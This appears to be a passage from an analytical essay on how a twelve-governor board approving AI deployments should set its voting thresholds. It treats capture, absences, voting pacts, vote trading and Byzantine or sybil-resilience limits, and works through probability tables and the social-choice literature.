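| 7 | 75% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 11.1% |
| 12 | 99% | 1.0% |

At a threshold of eight, a pass has to leave the deciding governor 80% sure that the system is safe, so the developer can let through one unsafe system for every four safe ones. At twelve, a pass has to convince the strictest governor. The board approves every safe system in all four rows, so it loses nothing by raising the threshold. Alonso and Câmara prove that all voters prefer unanimity if they rank the possible facts from best to worst in the same order and would agree on the decision once they knew the facts. If they share only the ranking, and most would reject the proposal without a test, a majority still prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority.

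Unanimity avoids deadlock here only because the developer can make its test as accurate as the strictest governor demands. Real tests for dangerous capabilities may not reach that accuracy, however much the developer spends.

A charter can also let the governors choose the tests. In the three-region example, they could order a test that identifies which region benefits. The eight governors from the other two regions would then refuse the system, even with the threshold still at eight.

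## What changes when governors coordinate their votes?

An outsider who captures five governors can make them vote as a bloc. Governors can also form a bloc without an outsider by agreeing among themselves how to vote. Such agreements can let a few governors control the whole board, but they can also make the board harder to bribe.

### What a voting record can show

Governors may vote alike because they read the same evidence and separately reached the same conclusion. They may also have an open alliance, which they announce to the rest of the board. In a vote trade, one governor supports a colleague's proposal in return for that colleague's support on a different proposal. Secret collusion is an alliance or a trade that governors hide.

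A voting record is a poor guide to which of these is happening. Suppose five governors rely on the same safety report, and each reads it correctly 90% of the time. Even without a pact, all five vote the same way in 59% of decisions, compared with 17% if they judged independently and were each right 70% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the chance that they vote alike in ten decisions in a row is only 0.5%, so such a run would look suspicious. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 60%. An observer therefore needs to know how clear the evidence was before treating agreement as a sign of a pact.

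Vote trading is hard to detect because it makes a governor vote against her own opinion, which the record shows only if someone wrote that opinion down beforehand. A charter could have each governor send a short assessment to an independent auditor before the discussion and explain any later change. Governors often change their minds for good reasons, so a mismatch between assessment and vote would only be a reason to ask questions.

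Conflict-of-interest rules don't necessarily prevent vote trading. During the railway boom of the 1840s, British parliamentary rules were meant to keep MPs' personal interests out of votes on new railway companies, but Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, cite evidence that MPs traded votes. A governor who has to stand aside from a decision about one developer could similarly trade her vote on another for a colleague's vote on the first.

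### How much a bloc can decide

The Banzhaf measure is a common way to calculate a bloc's influence. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, describe it as the probability that the other votes leave the decision to a given voter, if everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. For one governor, it uses the same 330 combinations as Coleman's measures but divides them by all 2,048 ways her eleven colleagues can vote, which gives 16.1%.

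When approval requires eight yes votes, a bloc of m governors decides the outcome if the others cast at least 8 − m yes votes but fewer than eight. A bloc of four needs between four and seven yes votes from the other eight governors, which happens in 70 + 56 + 28 + 8 = 162 of the 256 possible combinations of their votes.

| Governors in the bloc | Chance that the bloc decides | Sum of its members' separate figures |
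|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| 5 | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| 7 | 96.9% | 112.8% |

A bloc of five can also veto approval. It therefore decides the outcome whenever at least three of the other governors vote yes. If fewer do, the system is rejected however the bloc votes.

The last column shows why adding up members' figures doesn't work. The sum for seven governors is 112.8%, which can't be a probability. If exactly eight governors vote yes, each of those eight is pivotal, so the sum counts that outcome several times. Felsenthal and Machover show that the sum is always right for two voters but not for three or more.

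Influence over a decision is different from a share in a prize. A bloc that wins money can divide it among its members, but it can't divide influence in the same way, because each member has only as much influence as she can exert on how the bloc votes. The Shapley–Shubik index, the best-known measure of expected shares in a prize, therefore doesn't measure a member's influence. Leech (2004) applies the Banzhaf measure to blocs in an imaginary legislature of 100 members and argues that the Shapley–Shubik index is unsuitable for this purpose.

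### Five governors who control eight votes

Suppose a board of twelve governors needs eight yes votes to approve a deployment, and eight of the governors agree to vote together for whatever most of them want. If five of the eight favour a deployment, the other three must also vote yes, and the board approves it however the remaining four vote. The board can therefore approve a deployment that seven of its twelve governors oppose.

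A second agreement can further reduce the number of governors needed to approve a deployment. If five of the eight governors in the first agreement make their own pact to vote as their majority decides, three of them control those five votes, and so all eight. If three of those five do the same, two governors can approve a deployment, though the minutes would still record at least eight yes votes.

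These pacts make the board less accurate even when every member is honest. The table again assumes that each governor judges a system correctly 70% of the time and that R, the ratio of expected losses, is 10.

| Arrangement | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 72.4% | 0.95% | 0.30 |
| Eight governors follow their majority | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0.62 |
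| Pacts of eight, five and three, each inside the last | 78.4% | 21.6% | 1.90 |

The pact of eight turns a five-to-three majority among its members into eight yes votes, without using what the other four governors know. With all three pacts in place, the board is only as accurate as a majority vote among three people. Refusing every system would be better, with an expected loss of 0.80.

### Why pacts form and fall apart

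Governors might join a pact because it gives them more influence. In the next table, pact members all vote the way most of them prefer, and the other governors vote separately.

| Governors in the pact | Chance that one member decides the board's vote | Chance that one outsider does |
|---|---|---|
| none | n/a | 16.1% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 11.7% |
| 7 | 30.3% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 27.3% | 0% |

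In a pact of five, a member decides how the pact votes if the other four split evenly, which has a probability of 37.5%. The pact decides the board's vote 77.3% of the time, so each member has a 29.0% chance (37.5% × 77.3%) of deciding the board's vote. Each member gains influence by joining, even though the pact's 77.3% is less than the sum of the members' chances when they vote separately. Felsenthal and Machover make the general point that members can't work out whether to join a bloc by comparing its power with that sum.

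Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains why pacts to vote together tend to be unstable. In a committee of nine that decides by simple majority, each member starts with a 27.3% chance of deciding the result. If three members form a bloc, the chance rises to 39.1% for each of them and falls to 15.6% for each of the others. The other six can respond by forming two blocs of three, which gives all nine members 25.0%. Forming each bloc helped its own members, but everyone ends up with less influence than at the start. The three blocs could merge to bring everyone back to 27.3%, and then the process could begin again.

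The governors' pact of eight is unstable too. The four outsiders have no influence, so they could invite three of its members to join them in a pact of seven. All seven would gain, as long as the five governors left behind voted separately. But if those five formed their own bloc, approval would need both blocs, and each member of the seven would have a 15.6% chance of deciding the result, slightly less than before anyone made a pact.

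Gelman shows that blocs always reduce average influence under simple majority, but under a supermajority threshold of eight they can increase it. If the twelve governors divide into four blocs of three, each governor's chance of deciding the result rises from 16.1% to 18.8%. This happens because blocs make approval easier, since six supporters are enough if two of them sit in each of three blocs. A high threshold therefore gives governors an extra reason to form blocs, which partly undo the threshold's effect.

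These calculations assume that governors' votes are as unpredictable as coin tosses. When Gelman lets voters have different leanings, blocs form only if the two sides are roughly balanced. A governor who cares mainly about safety may also have little interest in influence for its own sake.

The pact of eight is also weak because it has no votes to spare. If five members favour deploying a system and three oppose it, the three must still vote for it, and any one of them can stop the deployment by breaking her promise. Under a secret ballot, the result would show that someone had broken the pact but not who. Members are more likely to keep their promises if they can see each other's votes and will need each other's help again. Even then, a governor who expects a disaster may decide that no future favour justifies voting for the system. A charter can weaken pacts further by declaring that promises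 about how to vote are not binding.

### Trading votes on different systems

Governors can help each other by trading votes, even without a lasting alliance. In 1973, the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams gave examples in which every trade benefits the two people who make it, but the committee as a whole ends up worse off because each trade harms people who aren't part of it.

Suppose the board has four governors from each of three regions, A, B and C, and must decide whether to release each of six AI systems, two from each region. Each governor gains 3 points when a system from their own region is released and loses 2 when a system from another region is released. If everyone votes on each system separately, the board refuses all six by eight votes to four.

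The governors from A and B could agree to vote for one system from A and one from B. Both would then pass by eight votes to four. Each governor from A or B would gain 3 from her own region's system and lose 2 from the other's, while each governor from C would lose 4. The other two pairs of regions could make the same trade with the remaining four systems.

| Trade | Each governor from A | Each governor from B | Each governor from C |
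|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| B and C | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| A and C | +1 | −4 | +1 |
| All three trades | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each trade adds 1 to the payoff of both governors who make it, whatever trades the others make. But if all three pairs trade, the board releases all six systems and every governor is worse off than if the board had released none.

The same trades can also be useful. If a release were worth 5 to its own region instead of 3, all three trades together would leave every governor 2 better off, whereas separate votes would block all six systems. Dal Bó notes that Coleman, Buchanan and Tullock approved of vote trading because it lets people express how strongly they feel. With a deployment board, though, the people who bear most of the harm may have no vote to trade.

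Koehler, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, proved that vote trading requires the same preferences that produce cycles, in which every option loses to another. The example contains such a cycle. A and B prefer releasing one system from each of their regions to releasing nothing. A and C prefer releasing only A's system to releasing both, and B and C prefer releasing nothing to releasing only A's. The cycle also shows why a trade may fail if the votes take place on different days. Once the board has approved A's system, the governors from A would do better to break their promise and vote against B's.

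A threshold of nine would prevent the trades in this example, because every release would need support from all three regions, and no set of releases benefits all three. But a higher threshold isn't a general solution. A follow-up to Riker and Brams's *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, published under the same main title, found that the paradox can also arise under unanimity.

*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) reports that the political scientists Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook tested the idea in 1980 and found that people do make such harmful trades in the laboratory. Participants did so mainly when they could make binding commitments, and several groups later reached a better outcome through further trading. This supports the case against enforceable vote trades, though it doesn't show how often real committees make harmful ones.

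### Promises that depend on the result

Governors can also offer each other things besides votes. In Lazrak and Zhang's model, committee members promise payments that are due only if the committee reaches a particular decision. The promised benefit need not be money. Legislators, for example, often amend a bill to win over doubtful colleagues, who get what they want only if the bill passes. An AI board could similarly attach a compensation fund to a release that puts one region at greater risk.

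Suppose seven governors would each gain 3 from a release and five would each lose 2. The release would benefit the governors by 11 in total, but it needs eight votes to pass. The supporters might try to win the eighth vote by promising one opponent slightly more than 2. That deal would be fragile, because the other four opponents would still lose 8 between them and could promise her more if the board refuses the release.

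Lazrak and Zhang look for promises that no group of members can profitably upset. They require every group large enough to block the proposal to have a combined gain of at least zero after all the promises. On this board, five governors can block, so the supporters must promise the five opponents at least 10 in total, enough to cover their whole loss, even though the supporters need only one more vote. The supporters would still have 11 left.

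Promises may be necessary even if the proposal already has enough support. If eight governors gain 3 each and four lose 2 each, the four opponents could offer one supporter up to 8 to change sides, and she would give up only 3 by accepting. The smallest total the supporters could promise to prevent this is about 5.7, all of it to the opponents.

Lazrak and Zhang prove that stable promises exist under any threshold, including unanimity, and that the proposal always passes if the members' combined gains exceed their losses. This result is more hopeful than the vote-trading paradox, but it assumes that members know each other's gains and losses, keep their promises, and never withdraw one without the recipient's consent. If members can withdraw promises freely, the model has no equilibrium for a committee of three with gains of −3, 2 and 2 that decides by simple majority. This is because a member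 who thinks a colleague's vote is unnecessary has a reason to cancel the promised payment.

The result also depends only on the committee's own gains and losses. The model would still predict approval if a release benefited the governors by 11 and harmed the public by 1,000. Promises of this kind are therefore safer when they change the terms of a release for the people it affects than when they reward governors personally.

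### When a group votes for something it doesn't want

Governors who coordinate may also misstate their preferences. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, ask when a group that doesn't know how anyone else will vote can still see that false votes would help it. They call a manipulation obvious if honest votes could lead to an outcome that every member of the group considers worse than anything the false votes could produce. They also call it obvious if the false votes could lead to an outcome that every member considers better than anything honest votes could produce.

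In a single yes-or-no vote with a threshold of eight, a group of governors can't gain by voting against its real preference. With three or more options, it is almost impossible to prevent groups from manipulating the result this way. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, among rules that consider only voters' first choices, the only ones free of obvious group manipulation let one person decide everything. On a board of twelve, any rule that always selects an option ranked first by more than half of the governors also has this problem.

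Suppose governors choose between full release, limited release and delay, and the board delays unless eight of them name the same form of release as their first choice. Four governors prefer full release, four prefer limited release, and all eight like delay least. If they vote honestly, the board may delay. If all eight name limited release, the board will choose it. Arribillaga and colleagues would class this as a manipulation, though the eight governors might reasonably call it a compromise.

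Voting separately on several connected questions creates a similar opportunity. For this case, Arribillaga and colleagues find the largest group size at which no group has an obvious manipulation. With n voters and a threshold of q on every question, that size is the smaller of q − 1 and n − q. For the twelve governors, it is four if the threshold is eight and five if the threshold is seven.

Suppose the board votes separately on whether to offer a system to the public and whether to connect it to the internet. Three governors want only public access and two want only the internet connection, but all five think doing both would be the worst result. If they vote honestly and the other seven support both measures, public access gets ten votes and the connection gets nine, so both pass. If all five instead vote only for public access, the connection gets at most seven votes and fails. Four governors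 couldn't be sure of blocking it, because the other eight could pass it without them.

In this example, the false votes protect the board from a combination that five governors consider dangerous. A final vote on the whole package, with the same threshold of eight, would be a better solution because the five could block the package honestly. The theory also assumes that members of a group know each other's preferences and can commit to voting together. It treats those preferences as fixed, so it can't show whether a group would change its mind after discussing the evidence.

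### When coordination protects the board

The strongest argument for letting governors make binding voting agreements comes from Dal Bó's model, in which an outsider can capture the board very cheaply by offering bribes that depend on whether a governor's vote is pivotal. A binding agreement with penalties prevents this, but informal promises to vote no don't.

Suppose the twelve governors agree, before any outsider approaches them, that anyone who votes yes on a harmful proposal must pay 50. An outsider who could have won with nine one-penny bribes now has to offer nine governors at least 50 each, or 450 in total. In Dal Bó's version, the penalties go to the members who vote no, which gives them a further reason to resist. The members can set the price of capture as high as they like, provided they have enough money to pay the penalties and some way to enforce them. Dal Bó suggests that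 political parties may partly serve this purpose for legislators.

This defence is hard to adapt to a deployment board. In the model, every member knows that the proposal is harmful, so a penalty for voting yes never punishes an honest vote. Governors often disagree about whether a system is safe, and the same penalty would discourage them from approving good systems. They could instead agree to report every offer from an outsider and heavily penalise anyone who hides one. That would leave them free to vote yes, but it would work only if someone could discover hidden offers.

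A binding agreement can also turn the board into a cartel. Dal Bó points out that members could use one to take the outsider's surplus. If an approval is worth 500 to the outsider and would cost the governors 120 in total, they could set the penalties so that the outsider would have to pay almost 500 to capture the board, then accept the money. This would leave the governors better off but do nothing for the people the system might harm.

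A board that uses a secret ballot to guard against bribery can't also rely on governors penalising each other for their votes, because nobody can see how a governor voted. Governors can still agree to report any bribes they are offered, because enforcing that agreement doesn't require knowing how anyone voted.

Dal Bó describes another defence that doesn't require governors to pay each other. Members of the US Congress can choose whether a bill must pass through one committee or two, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. A deployment board that suspected bribery could send an application to a second panel before its final vote. The charter would need to limit this power, or opponents could use it to delay any system they disliked.

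A ban on all coordination would remove these defences. If it also stopped governors from talking before a vote, it would prevent the kind of discussion that improved decisions in Goeree and Yariv's experiments. It would restrain honest governors most, since those who collude secretly would already be hiding it. A narrower rule could prohibit vote trades, personal payments and binding promises to vote a certain way, while allowing governors to share evidence, argue for a position and publish joint opinions. They should also be able to agree on conditions for a release, provided the full board sees them before it votes.

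## Can one rule withstand capture, absence and collusion together?

An outsider may capture some governors in the same month that others are ill and a few have agreed to vote together. Each threat has a different best defence, but the board has only one approval threshold.

### Two limits on the threshold

Under a seat count with n seats and a threshold of q, two sums decide whether the board gets a system right:

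1. The board keeps out an unsafe system if captured yes votes plus honest mistakes come to less than q.
2. The board approves a safe system if absences, captured no votes and honest refusals together come to no more than n − q.

With twelve governors and a threshold of eight, the first sum can be at most seven and the second at most four. Raising the threshold to nine changes these limits to eight and three.

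If each governor is right 70% of the time, an average of 3.6 of the twelve misjudge any given system. That is about half of the first allowance but 90% of the second, so under the second, one absence can easily block a safe system. The table shows what happens when two governors are captured or absent.

| Threshold | Unsafe approved, no threats | Unsafe approved, two captured in favour | Safe approved, no threats | Safe approved, two absent | Safe approved, two absent and two captured against |
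|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.9% | 15.0% | 88.2% | 65.0% | 25.5% |
| 8 | 0.95% | 4.7% | 72.4% | 38.3% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.17% | 1.1% | 49.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.16% | 25.3% | 2.8% | 0% |

At a threshold of eight, two captured yes votes make wrongful approval about five times as likely, and two absences roughly halve the share of safe systems that pass. Raising the threshold to nine brings wrongful approval back to about 1% even with two captured votes. But if two governors are absent rather than captured, the board approves only 14.9% of safe systems.

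The formula for the best threshold with honest governors can be extended to cover these threats. With R, the ratio of expected losses, at 10, honest yes votes justify approval if they outnumber honest no votes by at least 2.7. Let y be the number of captured yes votes and x the number of absences and captured no votes. The threshold should then be the smallest whole number q for which

q ≥ (14.7 + y − x)/2

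Each captured yes vote raises the best threshold by half a vote, and each absence or captured no vote lowers it by half a vote. The best threshold is therefore nine with two captured yes votes, seven with two absences, and eight with both or neither.

Nobody drafting a charter knows what y and x will be. If two captured yes votes and two absences are equally likely, the expected loss per system is 0.80 at a threshold of seven, 0.50 at eight and 0.52 at nine. Eight is a reasonable compromise in this example, though it isn't the best threshold for either threat alone.

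### When the threats combine

Under a seat count, captured yes votes make approval easier and absences make it harder, so the two partly cancel out. Collusion can make capture much worse. In the next table, the threshold is eight, and a pact means five governors all vote the way most of them prefer.

| Situation | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| No threats | 72.4% | 0.95% |
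| Two captured in favour | 85.0% | 4.7% |
| Two captured in favour, two absent | 55.2% | 1.1% |
| Pact of five, nobody captured | 81.3% | 5.8% |
| Pact of five, two of them captured in favour | 94.5% | 23.2% |
| The same pact, two governors outside it absent | 81.4% | 10.7% |

When an outsider has captured two of the pact's five members, all five vote yes if at least one of the other three misjudges an unsafe system, which happens 65.7% of the time. The system then needs three more votes from the seven governors outside the pact.

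Members who keep the pact against their own judgement add to the first sum, even though they are neither captured nor mistaken about the system. Raising the threshold to nine would still let through 8.3% of unsafe systems, compared with only 4.7% at a threshold of eight without the pact.

Although the effects of absence and capture partly cancel out, this doesn't protect the board, because an outsider can choose which result to pursue. If two governors are absent and the outsider captures two others and has them vote no, only 5.8% of safe systems pass.

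### Two-thirds in computer networks

Computer scientists have a separate argument for two-thirds, from designing systems that keep working when some parts fail or send false information. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger. Some are traitors and may tell different generals different things. The paper proves that, with only oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

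The smallest case has a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant is ordered to attack, but the second reports that he was ordered to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, if the second lieutenant is loyal and was ordered to retreat, he has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. The proof extends this result to twelve generals, four of them traitors, by treating each third of the generals as one.

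*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) applies this kind of reasoning to data stored on many servers. It uses "quorum" to mean any group of servers large enough to act for the whole system. On a board, that corresponds to a winning coalition, not a meeting quorum.

Suppose governors approve a release by signing an order digitally instead of voting at a meeting. The developer has two versions of a system, and the board wants to release at most one. Honest governors each sign for one version, but captured governors sign for both. If the board has twelve governors and approval takes seven signatures, any two groups of seven must share at least two members. If an outsider has captured those two, both versions can collect enough signatures.

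If the outsider may have captured up to f governors, the board needs to meet two conditions:

1. Any two approving groups must share more than f governors, so that at least one honest governor belongs to both and refuses to sign twice. Two groups of q share at least 2q − n, so 2q − n must be greater than f.
2. The honest governors must be able to approve a release when the captured ones refuse to sign, so q must be no more than n − f.

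A threshold can meet both conditions only if fewer than a third of the governors are captured (n > 3f).

| Threshold | Governors any two approving groups must share | Most captured governors, condition 1 | Most captured governors, condition 2 | Most captured governors, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

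On a board of twelve governors, eight is the lowest threshold that can tolerate three captured governors, and no threshold can tolerate four. A board of thirteen with a threshold of nine can tolerate four.

Absences tighten the second condition, since the board must be able to act without the absent governors as well as the captured ones. If c governors are absent, q can be at most n − f − c, and n must be at least 3f + 2c + 1. *SeeMoRe* (2019) derives this formula for a network in which some computers may lie and others may simply stop. *A PoW-less Bitcoin with Certified Byzantine Consensus* (2022) gives the example of an attacker stealing one computer's private key while another is down for maintenance. A board with three captured governors and one absent needs at least twelve seats, and with twelve seats the threshold has to be eight.

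These results assume that nobody can forge or alter the signatures. Malkhi and Reiter also consider data without that protection. For a board, this would mean a data centre asking governors what they had decided, with no signed record to check. The honest governors shared by any two groups would then have to outnumber the captured ones, so n must be greater than 4f. A threshold of eight would cope with only one captured governor, and coping with two would require a threshold of nine.

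### Why the argument doesn't settle a single vote

The overlap argument is about preventing two groups from approving conflicting things. In a single open vote, everyone sees the same twelve votes, so a captured governor can't vote yes with one group and no with another. There is no second approving group, so the argument gives no reason to prefer eight votes to seven.

Signatures also weaken the original two-thirds requirement. Lamport and colleagues show that if messages carry unforgeable signatures, loyal generals can agree on a plan however many traitors there are. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can detect this by comparing them. A board can avoid conflicting approvals just as simply by putting both versions to one recorded vote that can approve at most one.

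A board can also agree on the wrong decision. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither plan could then be called bad. The second claim fails for a deployment vote, because honest governors might split evenly over a system that would cause a disaster.

A developer can still cause trouble before the governors vote by showing different test results to different governors. Lamport and colleagues describe a similar fault in computers, where one broken component sends different readings to different processors. Giving every governor the same signed file would prevent this, but the results in the file could still be wrong.

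### A limit on every voting rule

Research on fake voters in online communities gives a separate argument for a supermajority, and this one does apply to a single vote. Computer scientists call fake or duplicate voters sybils. A captured governor poses a similar problem, because the voting rule has to count her vote like an honest one.

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019) assumes everyone votes. It shows that a proposal has the support of most genuine voters if its share of all votes is more than half plus half the share of fake voters. If three of twelve voters are fake, the proposal needs more than 62.5% (50% + 12.5%), which again means eight votes. Once a third of the voters are fake, they can block any change under this rule, though they still can't force one.

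Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, add absence to the problem. They want a rule with two properties:

- Safety means that a proposal passes only if most of the honest voters support it, including those who are absent.
- Liveness means that the honest voters who take part can pass a proposal if they all agree, whatever the fake voters do.

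Meir and colleagues give an example with five voters, two of them fake. The three honest voters all want to keep the status quo, but only one of them votes. Under simple majority, the two fake voters win by two to one. The solution they study is to add imaginary votes for the status quo, in proportion to the votes cast. Adding two here keeps the status quo by three to two.

The extra votes protect against the fake voters but also make change harder. If the two fake voters in the example opposed a proposal, the one honest voter who takes part couldn't pass it. Under a rule that requires more than 90% of the votes cast, outvoting them would take 19 honest yes votes.

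The main theorem gives the exact limit. If σ is the share of voters who are fake and μ the share who are honest but absent, a rule can have both properties only if

3σ + 2μ < 1

For the twelve governors, three times the number captured plus twice the number absent must be less than twelve. A board can therefore cope with three captured governors and one absence, or with two of each. Two captured governors and three absences are too many, as two situations show:

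1. The seven honest governors who attend all vote yes, and the two captured governors vote no. Liveness requires the board to approve.
2. The two captured governors and five honest ones vote yes, while the other two honest governors present vote no. The three absentees also oppose the system, so the ten honest governors are split five to five. Safety requires the board to refuse.

The vote is seven to two in both situations, with the same number absent, so no rule based on the votes can approve in one and refuse in the other.

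The limit has the same form as the one for computer networks, but for a different reason. Under a seat count on a board of n governors, f of them dishonest, q yes votes include at least q − f from honest governors. These are a majority of the n − f honest governors if 2q − n > f. The same condition ensures that any two approving groups share an honest member.

The theorem also supports a seat count. To make their rule safe whoever is absent, Meir and colleagues have to add more imaginary votes as attendance falls. The twelve governors would therefore need the same number of yes votes however many attend. If three governors might be captured, that number is eight.

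Two of the paper's illustrations are slightly too optimistic. Meir and colleagues say their rule can handle 20% fake voters and 20% absent, but 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 is exactly 1, and the theorem requires less than 1. In a group of ten with two fake voters and two absentees, safety would require seven yes votes, but only six honest voters take part. Their other example, 10% fake and 35% absent, also gives exactly 1.

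When absences are random, the limit for a very large group relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, because those who attend are representative of those who don't. This relaxed limit is unreliable for a small board. Suppose an outsider has captured two of the twelve governors, and four honest governors are absent at random. The relaxed rule would require six yes votes from the eight governors present. If the ten honest governors were split five to five, the board would approve the system 26% of the time.

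Proxy voting can also relax the limit. Meir and colleagues point out that in a yes-or-no vote, delegating to someone with the same opinion is equivalent to attending. An absence covered by such a proxy therefore doesn't count towards the limit. But a governor might unknowingly give her proxy to a captured colleague, which would be worse than leaving her seat empty, because a captured vote counts as three towards the limit of twelve and an absence counts as two.

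### What the guarantee is worth when governors make mistakes

Even within the limit, the two properties guarantee less than they seem to. Safety is measured against what most honest governors want, and they can be wrong. If an outsider captures three governors and makes them vote yes, and everyone attends, a threshold of eight is safe in this sense. But if each honest governor is right 70% of the time, the board still approves 9.9% of unsafe systems.

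Liveness also requires honest governors to be almost unanimous. If the three captured governors vote no, eight of the other nine must vote yes, which happens for only 19.6% of safe systems. The theorem shows that honest governors can approve a safe system in these conditions, but not how often they will.

Collusion can push a board past the limit without any further capture. In the pact described earlier, the two captured members need the support of only one honest member to make the other two vote yes against their own judgement. This has the same effect as four captured votes, one more than a threshold of eight can withstand.

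### Comparing whole designs

A board can also change how it counts votes, how it groups its governors and how many governors it has. The table compares five designs when each governor is right 70% of the time. In the last two columns, one-sixth of the governors are captured or absent (two on a board of 12, four on a board of 24). If the board is divided into separate groups, one governor in each group is captured or absent.

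| Design | Safe / unsafe approved, no threats | Unsafe approved, one-sixth captured in favour | Safe approved, one-sixth absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat count, 8 of 12 | 72.4% / 0.95% | 4.7% | 38.3% |
| Seat count, 9 of 12 | 49.3% / 0.17% | 1.1% | 14.9% |
| Attendance count, two-thirds of votes cast | 72.4% / 0.95% | 4.7% | 65.0% |
| Two groups of six, 4 yes votes needed in each | 55.4% / 0.50% | 2.7% | 27.9% |
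| Seat count, 16 of 24 | 72.5% / 0.02% | 0.51% | 23.8% |

A higher threshold reduces wrongful approval and increases deadlock, whatever the threat. Using a seat count instead of an attendance count has the same effects, but only when someone is absent. If two governors are captured in favour of approval and two others are absent, the board approves 1.1% of unsafe systems and 55.2% of safe ones under the seat count, compared with 5.8% and 80.6% under the attendance count. The difference is greatest if an outsider can influence the date of the meeting. If five honest governors are away and two of the seven present are captured, the board approves 16.3% of unsafe systems under the attendance count but can't approve anything under the seat count.

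Requiring approval from two separate groups also reduces wrongful approval and increases deadlock. Three governors in one group can block a release, whereas blocking one on a single board takes five. If captured governors are spread evenly across the two groups, the design has no clear advantage over a higher threshold.

Separate groups are much more useful when one outsider can capture many governors at once. Suppose two bodies each appoint six governors, and an outsider controls all six of one body's appointees.

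| Design | Unsafe approved, six captured in favour | Safe approved, no threats |
|---|---|---|
| Single board, threshold of 8 | 58.0% | 72.4% |
| Single board, threshold of 9 | 25.6% | 49.3% |
| Single board, threshold of 10 | 7.0% | 25.3% |
| Each body's governors vote as a separate group | 7.0% | 55.4% |

The separate groups protect the board just as well as a threshold of ten does, but they approve more than twice as many safe systems when nobody is captured. For this protection to hold, governors who are likely to be captured together have to be in the same group. If each group contained three governors from each body, the outsider would control three votes in each group and would need only one mistaken vote in each.

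With two groups, each appointing body still has a veto. Malkhi and Reiter allow for servers that are likely to fail together, such as those run by the same organisation. Their results imply that if one whole group may be captured, a board needs at least four groups to prevent conflicting approvals without giving any group a veto. The twelve governors could form four groups of three, with approval requiring two yes votes in each of at least three groups. In a single vote, the board would then approve 79.4% of safe systems and 3.4% of unsafe ones. An outsider who controlled one group could raise the approval rate for unsafe systems to 12.0%, or lower the rate for safe ones to 48.2%, but couldn't decide the result alone.

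Separate groups can also limit the effect of a pact. If all five governors in the earlier pact, two of whom are captured, sit in the same group of six, the board approves 4.6% of unsafe systems instead of 23.2%. If three sit in one group and two in the other, it approves 15.0%. Pacts are more likely to form within a group if its members share an appointer, but governors can also make pacts across groups.

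In the first comparison, enlarging the board reduces wrongful approval the most. If all governors attend and judge independently, going from twelve governors to 24 cuts the share of unsafe systems approved from about one in 105 to one in 4,400, and hardly changes the share of safe systems approved. By the test for conflicting approvals, the larger board can also withstand seven captured governors, while the smaller one can withstand three. Whether that makes capture harder depends on what each vote costs. In one model of bribery, doubling the board raised the price of an approval by only 43%.

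Requiring yes votes from two-thirds of all seats can cause deadlock when governors are absent. If four of the 24 governors are away, approval still takes 16 yes votes, which is 80% of the 20 who remain. Each honest governor supports a safe system only 70% of the time, so if the required share stays at 80%, adding governors makes refusal more likely. Requiring two-thirds of the votes cast instead would raise the share of safe systems approved from 23.8% to 60.8%.

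The larger board also loses its advantage if everyone relies on one safety report. With the shared report from the earlier example, 24 governors would approve 25.0% of unsafe systems, compared with 24.9% for 12.
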